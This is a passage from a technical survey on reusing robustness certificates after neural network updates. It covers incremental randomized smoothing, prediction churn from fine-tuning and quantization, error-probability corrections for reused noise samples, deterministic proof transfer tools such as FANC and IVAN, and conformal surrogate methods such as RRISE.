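On ImageNet at σ = 1, the compressed ResNet-50 had an ACR of 0.916, essentially the same as the original's 0.914, and used 1.5% of the bit operations. Finding a compressed ResNet-50 at σ = 0.5 took 72 hours even with IRS, compared with 43 hours for a similar search that rewards accuracy on noisy images.

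Yang and colleagues also compressed ViT-tiny, a small vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. Its ACR fell from 0.406 to 0.388, compared with 0.369 for a standard 4-bit method. The IRS guarantee doesn't depend on the architecture, which is why they argue that IRS works equally well for transformers. However, the speedup depends on how often the original and compressed models disagree, and they report no separate speedup for the transformer.

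### Missing comparisons

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the IRS speedups, and no published measurement covers a quantized or pruned transformer. The CLIP study described earlier changed the text prompts but not the network's weights. Two 2026 papers on faster certification, one by Park and colleagues and one by Lin and colleagues, mention IRS as related work but don't test it.

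The measured speedups come mainly from three convolutional networks, with 500 images per test and no error bars. Because both methods certify the same images, the small sample is less of a problem for a speedup than for an accuracy figure. The choice of networks is a bigger limitation, since the theory gives no way to predict how often a different architecture's predictions will change after an update.

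A more serious weakness is that Ugare and colleagues compared IRS only with CERTIFY, which uses the same number of copies for every image. Chen and colleagues had already made ImageNet certification at σ = 1 almost four times faster, without a cache, by choosing the number of copies separately for each image. They allowed a small loss of radius, so their speedup isn't directly comparable with the 1.24× to 1.33× that IRS achieved at equal ACR. But it suggests that a user with a single updated ImageNet network might save more time by adapting the sample size to each image than by reusing old results.

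For a fixed radius, the case for adaptive sampling is stronger, since Voráček's confidence sequences needed only a few hundred to a few thousand copies per decision on average. Adaptive sampling could also be combined with the cache, because a confidence sequence can bound ζ as well as p_A. The program would replay stored copies only until the bound on ζ was low enough to certify the required radius. For an image with a stored bound of 0.796 and a required radius of 0.5σ, ζ only has to be below about 0.10. A test planned in advance can establish that with 64 copies if f and f′ agree on all of them. Testing f′ directly, without the cache, takes about 19 copies if all of them fall in the top class, but about a fifth would not for this image, so a typical run would need well over 100.

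## Fine-tuned models and long chains of updates

The transfer theorem holds for any updated classifier f′, but Ugare and colleagues tested it only on quantized and pruned networks. Fine-tuning is usually meant to change some predictions. The closest published test of fine-tuning is Yang and colleagues' search for compressed networks, but its 1.32× speedup combines the effects of fine-tuning and quantization.

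### How much disagreement a required radius allows

Suppose a user requires a radius r. The transferred radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A − ζ) is at least r exactly when

ζ ≤ p_A − Φ(r/σ).

For p_A = 0.8, σ = 1 and r = 0.5, f and f′ may disagree on at most about 11% of the noisy copies. The table gives this tolerance for other cases. A dash means that f itself has no certificate at that radius.

| p_A | r = 0.25σ | r = 0.5σ | r = σ | r = 2σ |
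|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.001 | – | – | – |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.11 | – | – |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.06 | – |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.013 |

The observed disagreement rate has to be lower than the tolerance, because the program uses an upper confidence bound on ζ. With 1,000 replayed copies and a tolerance of 0.11, f′ can disagree on at most about 78 of them.

Although inputs with p_A near 1 lose the most when the aim is the largest provable radius, they tolerate the most disagreement at a small fixed radius. But they benefit little from the cache. For p_A = 0.99 and r = 0.5σ, about 20 copies are enough with or without the cache, if none gives an unfavourable result.

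### How often fine-tuning changes predictions

Predictive churn is the share of inputs on which two models' predictions differ. On noisy copies of a single image, it equals ζ. Accuracy is a poor guide to churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with 90% and 91% accuracy, which may disagree on 1% to 19% of inputs. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves the upper limit, which is the sum of the two error rates. Likewise, if f and f′ each return the top class on 80% of an image's noisy copies, ζ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

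No published study appears to have measured churn on inputs with Gaussian noise after fine-tuning, so the available evidence comes from clean inputs. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021), Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 images, then continued training from the same weights with 1,000 more. The new model disagreed with the old one on 47.6% of test images from CIFAR-10 and 26.9% of those from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Networks trained on so few images make many mistakes, so churn is probably far lower for well-trained models.

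Jiang and colleagues reduced the churn by distillation, training the new model on a mixture of the true labels and the old model's outputs. The rates fell to 29.1% and 22.6%, and accuracy was at least as high as for a network retrained from scratch.

Even quantization can change more predictions than Ugare and colleagues' results suggest. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that converting vision models to 8-bit form changed 2.4% to 4.1% of their decisions even when accuracy held. Ugare and colleagues' 8-bit networks changed about 0.1% or fewer on noisy copies, possibly because only their last layer was in 8-bit form. In the 2026 paper, the same model was also converted twice, with different sets of 256 images to calibrate the number ranges. The two versions disagreed with each other about as often as a converted model disagreed with the original. Repeating a conversion with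 new calibration images therefore counts as an update and requires a new bound on ζ.

The next table shows how these rates would change the certified radius of an input with p_A = 0.8 and σ = 1 if the rates also held under noise. The original radius is 0.84.

| Update | Disagreement | Transferred radius |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit conversion, lowest rate | 2.4% | 0.76 |
| 8-bit conversion, highest rate | 4.1% | 0.70 |
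| SVHN, more training with distillation | 22.6% | 0.19 |
| SVHN, more training | 26.9% | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, more training with distillation | 29.1% | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, more training | 47.6% | none |

Models that agree on clean images can disagree on altered ones. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared pairs of CIFAR-10 models built to resist attacks. Even when a more robust model replaced a less robust one, attacks succeeded on roughly 2% to 6% of images where they had failed before.

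Fine-tuning made this much worse in some cases. In one, Angioni and colleagues fine-tuned the replacement on clean images to raise its accuracy and preserve the old model's correct answers. The share of clean images that only the old model classified correctly fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but the share of images newly vulnerable to attack rose from 5.3% to 40.4%. When they also trained for agreement on adversarial examples, the share newly vulnerable was 4.9%. These results come from attacks, not certificates, but they suggest that distillation meant to keep ζ low should use noisy copies of the images.

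Language models show a similar range. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that a minor version update reliably changed the results on 21% of benchmark questions and a generational update on 28%, with gains and losses partly cancelling out in the average. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) trained models to judge which questions they could answer. After this training, which questions they got right changed no more than it does through random variation between repeated attempts.

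The effect of fine-tuning varies so much that it is worth measuring before choosing a certification method. Replaying 20 stored copies for each of 500 images gives 10,000 comparisons and takes about ten seconds for an ImageNet network at the 2019 speed. The result can't certify anything because it is only an average. An average disagreement of 3% could mean none on nine images out of ten and 30% on the tenth.

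### Updates that make a model more robust

A transferred radius is never larger than the original, even when the update improves robustness. The more the update helps, the smaller the transferred radius becomes, because noisy copies that switch to the top class also count as disagreement. Suppose fine-tuning raises the top-class probability from 0.8 to 0.9. At least 10% of the noisy copies must have changed class, so ζ is at least 0.1 and the transferred radius is at most 0.52σ. Applying the formula directly to f′ gives 1.28σ.

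Counting only switches away from the top class would avoid the apparent loss, but the radius still couldn't exceed the original 0.84σ. Adding a lower bound on switches towards the top class would let the certificate reflect some of the improvement, but no more than direct sampling does. If 1,000 of 10,000 replayed copies switch towards the top class and none switch away, the combined bound on the top-class probability is about 0.886. Counting how often f′ returns the top class on those 10,000 copies gives 0.890. A model tuned on noisy images to raise p_A, as in Fu and Wang's method, therefore needs direct sampling.

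### Chains of updates

A deployed model often goes through many versions. If each version's certificate is derived from the previous one, every step subtracts another bound on ζ. With 1,000 copies per step, each bound is at least 0.0069 even if the update changes nothing. Ten such steps reduce the radius of an input with p_A = 0.8 from 0.84σ to 0.62σ.

Comparing each version directly with the certified original avoids most of this loss. The program subtracts only one bound, which leaves 0.82σ in this example. The number of runs stays the same because the cache already holds the original's predictions. The true disagreement with the original is never more than the sum of the disagreements between successive versions, and it can be much less if a later update reverses an earlier change.

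Real drift can still accumulate under direct comparison. If every version changed the prediction on a further 1% of the noisy copies, an input with p_A = 0.8 would lose its certificate at r = 0.5σ by the eleventh version. Certifying the current version from scratch and using it as the new reference resets the disagreement to zero. The new certificate also reflects any robustness gained since the last full certification.

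Direct comparison also gives each certificate a smaller maximum error probability. In a step-by-step chain, the certificate for version K depends on the stored bound and on K bounds on ζ, so it can fail with probability up to α + Kα_ζ. With direct comparison, each certificate fails with probability at most α + α_ζ, and the probability that any of the K certificates is false is at most α + Kα_ζ. For 20 versions with α = α_ζ = 0.001, the probability of any false certificate is at most 2.1% per input. Certifying each version separately at 0.2% would raise that limit to 4%.

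To keep the limit for all 20 versions at 0.2%, the program can divide α_ζ by 20. In the earlier example with 20 disagreements in 10,000 copies, this raises the bound on ζ from 0.0038 to 0.0044 and lowers the radius only from 0.814 to 0.812.

Sharing a cache also makes errors occur together. If the stored bound on p_A is too high for some image, it is too high for all 20 versions, and all 20 certificates for that image may be false. Separate runs with new noise would rarely fail together. A stricter error probability α for the stored bound is therefore worthwhile. In the same example, lowering α from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduces the original radius only from 0.828 to 0.825.

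### Choosing a model after seeing the stored results

These limits all assume that nobody used the stored noisy copies to choose or train the new versions. In the extreme case, if an engineer trained f′ to reproduce the stored predictions, the program might find no disagreements on the replayed copies even if f′ behaved quite differently on new ones. The bound on ζ would then be meaningless, but the bound on p_A would remain valid because it concerns only f.

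Picking the best of several candidates introduces a milder bias. Suppose 1,000 candidates each disagree with f on 0.4% of an image's noisy copies, and their disagreement counts vary independently. In a sample of 10,000 copies, the average count is 40, but the lowest of the 1,000 counts is typically about 21. The usual upper bound for 21 disagreements is 0.0039, slightly below the true rate of 0.004. If the list of candidates was fixed in advance, dividing α_ζ by 1,000 corrects this and raises the bound to 0.0052.

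If a developer designs each new candidate after seeing the last result, a list fixed in advance doesn't cover the candidates. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019) solved this problem for a system that tests successive models on one test set, in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*. The system can check conditions such as a limit on how many predictions may change. If developers don't see the results, an error probability δ can be split among H models, with δ/H for each. If they learn whether each model passed, the next model may depend on the whole history. There are 2ᴴ possible histories of passes and failures, so each test gets δ/2ᴴ.

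This correction increases the required sample size only moderately, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of the error probability. For 32 models, δ = 0.0001 and a margin of one percentage point, Renggli and colleagues need about 157,000 test examples instead of 63,000. The same counting argument applies to a bound on ζ. With α_ζ = 0.001, 32 versions and 10,000 copies, the lowest possible bound rises from 0.0007 to 0.0029.

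Renggli and colleagues also offer a rule that needs fewer test samples, which retires the test set as soon as one model passes. Every earlier result must have been a failure, so only H histories are possible and δ/H is enough. A certification cache could work the same way by dividing 100,000 copies into ten blocks and switching to a new block after every pass.

An automatic search for compressed networks usually produces more information than whether a candidate passed or failed. Yang and colleagues' search returned the change in average certified radius for every candidate. Because this change can take many values, the number of possible histories grows much faster than with pass-or-fail results. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by certifying the final networks from scratch.

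*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that because image classifiers are similar to one another, a test set can be reused more times before its results become unreliable. For the same reason, stored noise can probably be reused more times when the candidates derive from the same network, but the paper leaves open how to turn similarity into a reliable statistical bound.

Fresh noise removes the bias for the final model but eliminates most of the saving, because f has to run again too. In the worked example, the transfer would then take 20,000 runs, compared with about 23,000 for sampling f′ alone. Reserving some stored copies for the final test preserves the saving, as long as the search uses neither the results on those copies nor any bound on p_A computed from them.

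Ugare and colleagues suggest shipping caches to other users, which requires more care. Anyone who receives the seeds can tune a model on the stored copies, by accident or to obtain a better certificate. A customer or regulator who doesn't trust the developer should therefore choose the noise after receiving the final weights. A wrong bound on p_A for one image in a shared cache can also affect every recipient's certificate for that image.

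### Updates confined to the last layers

Engineers often retrain only a network's last layer, which turns a list of features into class scores. This can still change many predictions. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) found that CLIP and its fine-tuned versions, some of which had only a new last layer, gave diverse predictions on ImageNet. Transferring a certificate may then fail, but the program can recompute it from stored features with little computation, as in the earlier CLIP example.

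For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, applying a new last layer to stored features takes about 2 million multiplications per noisy copy, compared with roughly 4 billion for running the full network. The certified radius can also be larger than it was before the update. The program needs the features of a separate set of noisy copies to guess the top class.

Storage is the main limitation. A ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features per copy. At 32 bits per feature, 100,000 copies take up about 0.8 gigabytes per image, so 500 images need about 410 gigabytes. Storing only 10,000 copies reduces this to 41 gigabytes but lowers the largest possible radius from 3.81σ to 3.20σ.

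*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* tests an adapted version of certificate transfer on new CLIP prompts. On ImageNet, it ran at 0.94 to 1.68 times the speed of full certification, compared with 46 times for stored features. The paper also tests replacing the stored features with a normal distribution fitted to them, which is 137 times faster than full certification. For 2,048 features, the distribution would take about 17 megabytes per image. But this method does not guarantee its radii, because the real features may not follow a normal distribution, and some of the radii were slightly too large.

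Stored features are useful only up to the first layer that changes. Fu and Wang's LoRA corrections alter every attention layer, so the final features have to be recomputed. If only the last few layers of a transformer change, the program could store the inputs to those layers, but ViT-B/16 has about 150,000 such values per noisy copy, about as many as the noisy image itself. Storing them for 100,000 copies would take about 60 gigabytes.

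The selection problem applies here too. Stored features of noisy images are convenient training data for a new last layer, but certifying a layer trained on them requires new noise samples.

### When to sample again

A new noise level always requires new samples. A new input does too, unless it lies inside the certified ball of an old input, in which case its radius for f is at least the old radius minus the distance between the two inputs. None of the old results transfer to a model fine-tuned for a different set of classes, because the two models' predictions aren't comparable.

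For an input with a required radius r, the choice can follow these steps:

1. Sample f′ directly if σ or the input is new, if f has no certificate at r, or if the update was meant to improve robustness.
2. If only the last layer changed and its input features are in the cache, recompute the predictions from them. Use new noise if anyone trained or selected the layer on those features.
3. Otherwise, estimate ζ on a few stored copies set aside for this purpose. If it is close to or above p_A − Φ(r/σ), sample f′ directly.
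4. If ζ is low enough, compare f′ with the certified original on stored copies that played no part in training or choosing it. If there are none, sample f′ directly.
5. Certify r if the lower bound on p_A minus the upper bound on ζ is at least Φ(r/σ). If not, sample f′ directly with its own share of the error probability.
6. When many inputs fail step 5, certify the current version in full and make it the new reference.

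## How deterministic verifiers reuse proofs after an update

As with randomized smoothing, a deterministic verifier's proof applies to one particular network, so it doesn't automatically cover the network after its weights change. The verifier can reuse bounds and case distinctions from the earlier proof, whereas randomized smoothing reuses samples.

### Bounds and case splits

The verifier starts from a region of inputs, such as all versions of an image in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.02. For every neuron in the first layer, it computes a range of values that holds for the whole region. It uses these to compute the ranges for the second layer, and continues layer by layer to the class scores. If the correct class's score is provably higher than all the others, no input in the region can change the prediction.

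The ranges are usually wider than necessary because they ignore some of the relationships between neurons' values. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −1 to 1. The ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, adds to the problem. If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier has to allow for both behaviours at once.

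Splitting the input region narrows the ranges a verifier computes. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, give the example of a small network with one input between −5 and 3, whose output must stay between −2 and 12. Over the whole region, the verifier can show only that the output lies between 0 and 13. If it splits the region at −1, it gets ranges of 2 to 10 and 0 to 5 for the two parts, which proves the property. A verifier can also split on a ReLU, treating its positive and negative inputs as separate cases. A complete verifier keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is faster but fails to prove some true properties.

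### Checking old templates on the new network

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reuse bounds from the middle of the network in a tool called FANC. It is meant for attacks that create many regions per image. For example, an attacker who can change any 2-by-2 patch of a 28-by-28 image has 729 positions to choose from, and the verifier has to prove each one harmless. The effects of these changes often overlap in later layers, so a single set of ranges, called a proof template, can cover many of them. FANC works as follows:

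1. On the original network, find a large perturbation of part of the image that the verifier can still prove harmless. Store the resulting ranges at a chosen layer as a template.
2. After an update, run the unaltered image through the new network up to that layer, and widen the template to include the result and a small margin around it.
3. Run the verifier on the new network from the template to the last layer. Discard the template if the proof fails.
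4. For each region, compute the ranges only up to the chosen layer. If they fit inside a valid template, the region is proven. Otherwise, continue to the last layer as usual.

Step 3 proves the template on the new network, so the template from the old network is only a guess. A bad template wastes time but cannot cause a false proof. IRS, however, uses the stored bound on p_A in the new certificate, so an error in that bound carries over to the certificate for f′.

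FANC verified quantized versions of four networks up to 4.1 times as fast as the same verifier without templates, with a median speedup of 1.55×. The networks had 1,400 to 8,960 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 photographs or MNIST handwritten digits. These speedups exclude the time needed to create the templates. With that time included, the speedup for verifying an original network and one quantized version ranged from 0.99× to 2.35×.

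Much of FANC's speedup comes from sharing templates among regions, not from transferring them between networks. On a seven-layer MNIST network, FANC was 2.8 times as fast as verifying from scratch even when nothing had been pruned. With 10% of the weights pruned, verification took 31.1 seconds per image without templates and 11.4 seconds with the old ones. Creating new templates would have added about 11 seconds. The speedup stayed near 2.8× up to 60% pruning, then fell to 1.09× at 70%. At 80%, FANC was slightly slower than verifying from scratch.

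FANC gives no overall speedup for L∞ attacks, because each image has only one region and creating the templates takes more time than using them saves. An L2 ball is also a single region, so FANC would probably not help with the kind of guarantee smoothing provides.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* why templates sometimes fail. A template must treat a neuron as unstable if it is unstable in any region the template covers. With too many unstable neurons, the ranges become too wide to prove anything. This problem is usually milder in later layers, but a template there saves less work. They tested many regions on the same network, not on updated versions, but updated networks face the same trade-off.

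With templates at fixed layers, as in earlier work, verification ran at 0.86 to 1.91 times its ordinary speed. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries 200 regions per image and uses templates only at layers where it predicts a net gain. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, the fixed templates covered 0.5% of the regions and slowed verification, while FastCert's covered 88.7% and made it 1.17 times as fast. On average, FastCert was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed templates.

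### Reusing the case splits

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that reuses the splits a complete verifier made on the original network. The splits form a tree whose root is the full problem. Each split on a ReLU adds two branches, and the leaves are the cases the verifier proved. Because the input to a ReLU is either negative or not, the leaves cover every input in the region whatever the weights are. The verifier therefore proves the whole property for the new network if it can prove every leaf. If it fails on a leaf, it splits that leaf further.

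In the paper's worked example, the original proof took nine runs of the bounding procedure, one for each node of the tree. Verifying the updated network takes five runs, because it starts from the tree's five leaves.

IVAN also removes splits that hardly improved the bounds the first time. It deletes such a split and one of its two branches, then moves the other branch up to replace it. The smaller tree still covers every input. In the example, it has three leaves, so the new proof takes only three runs. If IVAN needs further splits, it favours the ReLUs that worked well on the original network.

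The table compares IVAN with verification from scratch on quantized networks. The columns for the old tree show the speedup from reusing the splits without removing or reordering any.

| Network | Neurons | 16-bit, old tree | 16-bit, full IVAN | 8-bit, old tree | 8-bit, full IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 512 | 2.51 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,508 | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
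| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 6,244 | 1.43 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 6,756 | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

Reusing the old tree alone often helps little, so much of the gain comes from improving it. The speedup is smaller for 8-bit networks, whose weights differ more from the originals. On aircraft collision avoidance networks with only 300 neurons each, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast for 16-bit versions and 3.1 times as fast for 8-bit ones. The paper's largest speedup, 43×, was on a single property, where IVAN cut the tree from 345 nodes to 28 and the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. Properties that are easy to prove take slightly longer with IVAN, but they account for little of the total time.

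Large weight changes eliminate the benefit of reusing proofs. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as starting from scratch. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks, taking about 1.75 times as long on one. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than the changes quantization, pruning or fine-tuning cause in practice, but their experiments cover only quantization and random changes.

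Some of a complete verifier's results cannot be reused after the weights change. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) store combinations of ReLU states for which the verifier has ruled out any violation, and skip them in later, narrower queries on the same network. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. But a combination that is safe with the old weights may be unsafe with the new ones, so their soundness proof requires the network to stay the same. A split stays valid after an update because it only divides the problem into cases.

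### Allowing for weight changes in advance

Wei and Liu consider networks that keep learning while in use, such as one that adapts its predictions to a particular person's movements. Such a network would otherwise need a new proof after every small update. They replace each weight with a range, so that a weight of −2, for example, becomes −2.1 to −1.9, and verify this interval network once. The proof covers the updated network as long as every weight stays within its range, so the program only has to check the new weights against the ranges. Wider ranges allow larger updates but loosen the bounds.

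They tested this on a four-layer network that predicts human motion, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer and very small updates. Verification from scratch took 11.55 seconds per update. Reusing the old splits reduced this to 3.90 seconds, and adding the interval network reduced it to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer changed, the program could also store the ranges of the layer before it, which cut the time from 11.4 seconds to 0.12 seconds. On an image classifier, the time for general updates fell from 74.8 seconds to 7.8 seconds. For the motion network, however, the verifier proved the property for only about 93% to 94% of the input region, even when it started from scratch.

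For changes to the last layer alone, the IVAN paper derives a limit below which the old proof still works. Suppose the verifier has proven that the right class's score exceeds a rival's by at least m, and that the outputs of the previous layer never have an L2 length above η. The rival then cannot overtake the right class as long as

δ ≤ m/(√2 · η),

where δ is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. With m = 2 and η = 10, δ can be up to 0.14.

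### Bounding the difference between two networks

Differential verification bounds the difference between two networks' outputs directly. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this approach for networks with the same structure. It pairs each neuron in f with its counterpart in f′ and bounds how far their values can differ, layer by layer. If a neuron has the value n in f and n′ in f′, and the next layer multiplies these by the weights w and w′, the difference becomes

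w′n′ − wn = w′(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)n.

Suppose n and n′ are equal and lie between 0 and 10, and an update changes the weight from 1.9 to 2.0. Analysing the networks separately gives ranges of 0 to 19 and 0 to 20, which allow a difference anywhere from −19 to 20. The formula gives a difference of 0.1n, which is at most 1.

*NeuroDiff* (2020) tightens the bounds by keeping the differences as linear formulas for longer instead of reducing them to numbers at each step. *DiffRNN* (2020) extends the approach to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

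A bound on the difference can prove robustness when combined with a proof for f. Ugare and colleagues point out in the FANC paper that the bound is not enough by itself. If the right class leads every other class in f by at least m throughout the region, and the update reduces that lead by at most D, then f′ keeps the prediction whenever m is greater than D. This resembles the IRS condition that p_A − ζ must exceed one half.

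However, D is a worst-case bound for every input in the region, while ζ is a probability under noise around one input. Even if ζ is only 0.001, the models may disagree completely on inputs that the noise rarely produces. A small D does not guarantee a small ζ either, because noisy copies near a decision boundary can change class when the scores barely move. Most noisy copies also lie far outside the small regions that verifiers usually analyse, where D does not apply. In practice, ζ is easier to estimate because it only requires running the models, whereas a verifier has to calculate D through every layer, and its bounds tend to loosen from one layer to the next.

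### Comparison with smoothing

A deterministic proof has no error probability α, and reusing parts of an old proof does not add one, so an engineer can verify a thousand candidates or a long chain of updates without the corrections that smoothing needs. But the proof covers only the network as the verifier represents it. In the FANC experiments, the program converted quantized weights back to floating-point numbers before calculating with them, so the proofs cover the rounded weights but not the further rounding on a device that calculates in 8-bit integers. Smoothing can sample the model on the device, so its estimates include the effects of that rounding.

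Smoothing works on much larger networks than those used to test deterministic proof reuse. Ugare and colleagues tested IRS on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The largest network in the FANC and IVAN experiments had 9,508 neurons, and the largest in the 2026 experiments by Das and colleagues had 8,448. The 2026 competition showed that verifiers themselves can handle much larger networks than these. IVAN also requires both networks to have the same architecture, while IRS needs only their predictions.

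The deterministic methods certify f′ itself, which needs one run per prediction, while smoothing certifies the smoothed version of f′, which may need 100 or more. This matters especially for compressed models, because 100 runs add far more computation than quantization removes. But smoothing only requires the network to classify noisy images well, while deterministic verification needs a network whose bounds stay narrow. Ugare and colleagues tested FANC only on robustly trained networks, because the verifier failed most of the time on others even before any update.

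## Predicting certified radii with a calibrated surrogate

Smoothing is slow because CERTIFY estimates the top-class probability p_A from scratch for every input. Incremental certification avoids part of this work after a model update, but it needs stored results for the same input. Two methods from 2026, RRISE and ProxC, share work across inputs instead. They sample f heavily once on a set of example images, then certify each new image with 1 to 51 network runs. A third, Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, replaces the noisy runs with a calculation. All three give weaker guarantees than sampling.

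### Learning class probabilities from stored counts

A surrogate is a network that takes a noise-free image and predicts the share of its noisy copies that f would assign to each class. It is trained on images paired with class counts from ordinary sampling. In *Accelerated Smoothing*, Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024) trained surrogates for CIFAR-10 on counts from 100,000 noisy copies per image. Collecting the counts took 180 to 190 hours, and training took 15 to 70 minutes.

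Their program takes the class from 100 noisy copies and the radius from the surrogate, and it abstains if the surrogate's top class differs. To compute the radius, it multiplies the surrogate's probability for that class by 100,000 and enters the product into the Clopper–Pearson formula as if it were a real count. This was nearly 600 times as fast as sampling, and the average certified radius fell by only 5% to 10%.

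However, the result is not a valid confidence bound. The Clopper–Pearson formula accounts for sampling error, but the program drew no sample of that size. The error comes from the surrogate's prediction, which the formula does not cover. If the surrogate predicts 0.99 for an image whose true p_A is 0.90, the program reports a radius of 2.29σ instead of 1.28σ. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogate can overestimate the radius.

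RRISE, which Park and colleagues published in June 2026, adds a correction for this error. Its surrogate starts as a copy of f, and training changes only the final part, which turns features into class probabilities. The training targets come from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. A separate calibration step then measures how far the surrogate overestimates.

### The conformal calibration step

Conformal calibration uses a model's errors on held-out examples to limit its errors on new ones. RRISE uses it to find a single number δ, which it subtracts from every prediction:

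1. Take M images that played no part in training the surrogate. Run the surrogate on each and record its top class and that class's probability, q_A.
2. Run f on many noisy copies of each image and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the true probability of the surrogate's class, with error probability β.
3. Subtract this bound from q_A. A positive difference means that the surrogate's probability is higher than the one sampling can support.
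4. Sort the M differences from smallest to largest and set δ to the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up. If that difference is negative, set δ to zero.
5. For a new image, run the surrogate once. If q_A − δ is above one half, report its class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(q_A − δ).

With M = 1,000 and γ = 0.05, δ is the 951st smallest difference. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its difference is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, so it is at most δ with probability at least 95%. In that case, q_A − δ is no higher than the lower bound that sampling would have produced. That bound is valid with probability at least 1 − β, so the total failure probability is at most β + γ.

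Calibrating against the surrogate's own class also guards against errors in the surrogate's predicted class. If f returns the surrogate's class on more than half of the noisy copies, no other class can be more common, so the smoothed classifier g must also predict it.

This guarantee is marginal, so it limits errors only on average over inputs. CERTIFY's guarantee is pointwise, so for any given image, it returns a false certificate with probability at most 0.1% over the noise. The surrogate gives the same answer every time, so if it overestimates an image's radius, it does so on every run. A marginal failure level of 5% would allow it to be wrong on every image of a class that makes up 5% of the data.

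As with CERTIFY, the limit on the failure probability applies across all inputs, including those that are not certified. Park and colleagues state that when the radius is positive, the surrogate's class matches g's prediction with probability at least 1 − β − γ. If they mean the probability among certified images, their proof does not support the claim. With a failure level of 25% and 40% of images certified, up to 62.5% of the certificates could be false without violating the guarantee.

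### How much radius the calibration leaves

RRISE depends heavily on the choice of failure level. Park and colleagues used 25% for their main results, while smoothing usually uses 0.1%. The table shows δ at stricter levels on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The number in brackets is the largest radius RRISE could report with that δ, even if the surrogate were completely certain.

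| Failure level | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.02 (2.05σ) | 0.16 (0.99σ) | 0.10 (1.28σ) |
| 10% | 0.14 (1.08σ) | 0.44 (0.15σ) | 0.33 (0.44σ) |
| 5% | 0.22 (0.77σ) | 0.57 (none) | 0.45 (0.13σ) |
| 1% | 0.40 (0.25σ) | 0.76 (none) | 0.66 (none) |

A stricter failure level reduces the certified radius far less with sampling than with RRISE. If 80% of 10,000 noisy copies fall in the top class, tightening the level from 25% to 1% lowers the radius certified by sampling only from 0.83σ to 0.81σ. RRISE's radii shrink much more because it subtracts the same δ from every prediction, and at a strict level the images on which the surrogate is most wrong determine δ.

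The paper's main result is that RRISE's certified accuracy at radius zero stays within 0.84 percentage points of that of sampling with 10,000 copies. The gap was largest on CIFAR-100, where RRISE scored 33.91% and sampling 34.75%. But RRISE also scores 33.91% with δ = 0.76, when q_A − δ can be at most 0.24 and the method cannot certify anything. The score is evidently calculated without δ and measures how often the surrogate's class is right. The result therefore shows that the surrogate classifies about as well as g, but it doesn't show that RRISE certifies as many images as sampling does.

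Park and colleagues also compare radii for images whose lower bound on p_A lies between 0.5 and 0.75. The averages for RRISE and sampling agree to two decimals on every dataset. This agreement is weak evidence, because the radius in that range must lie between 0 and 0.67σ. At σ = 0.25, the middle of the range is 0.08, and they report an average of 0.08 for both methods.

Their experiments do show that starting from f helps. They added the same calibration to a surrogate like the one Bhardwaj and colleagues used, which starts from random weights. On CIFAR-100 at the 25% level, its δ was 0.98, so it could certify nothing. Starting it from f's weights reduced δ to 0.42. When RRISE also started from f and trained all of its layers, not just the last part, δ was 0.00 after two passes through the training data, compared with 0.16 for the version in the main results.

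Park and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the training objective. RRISE uses cross-entropy, which is linear in the target, so random errors in the stored counts average out. The earlier surrogate minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is nonlinear and adds a bias proportional to 1/n, though this should be small with n = 10,000 copies. The two methods also use different criteria to select their final weights, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

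### When the surrogate pays for itself

Each RRISE query takes one run, but computing the stored counts for CIFAR-10 took 500 million runs. RRISE therefore takes fewer total runs than sampling 10,000 copies per query only after about as many queries as there are training images, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10 and 100,000 for Tiny ImageNet.

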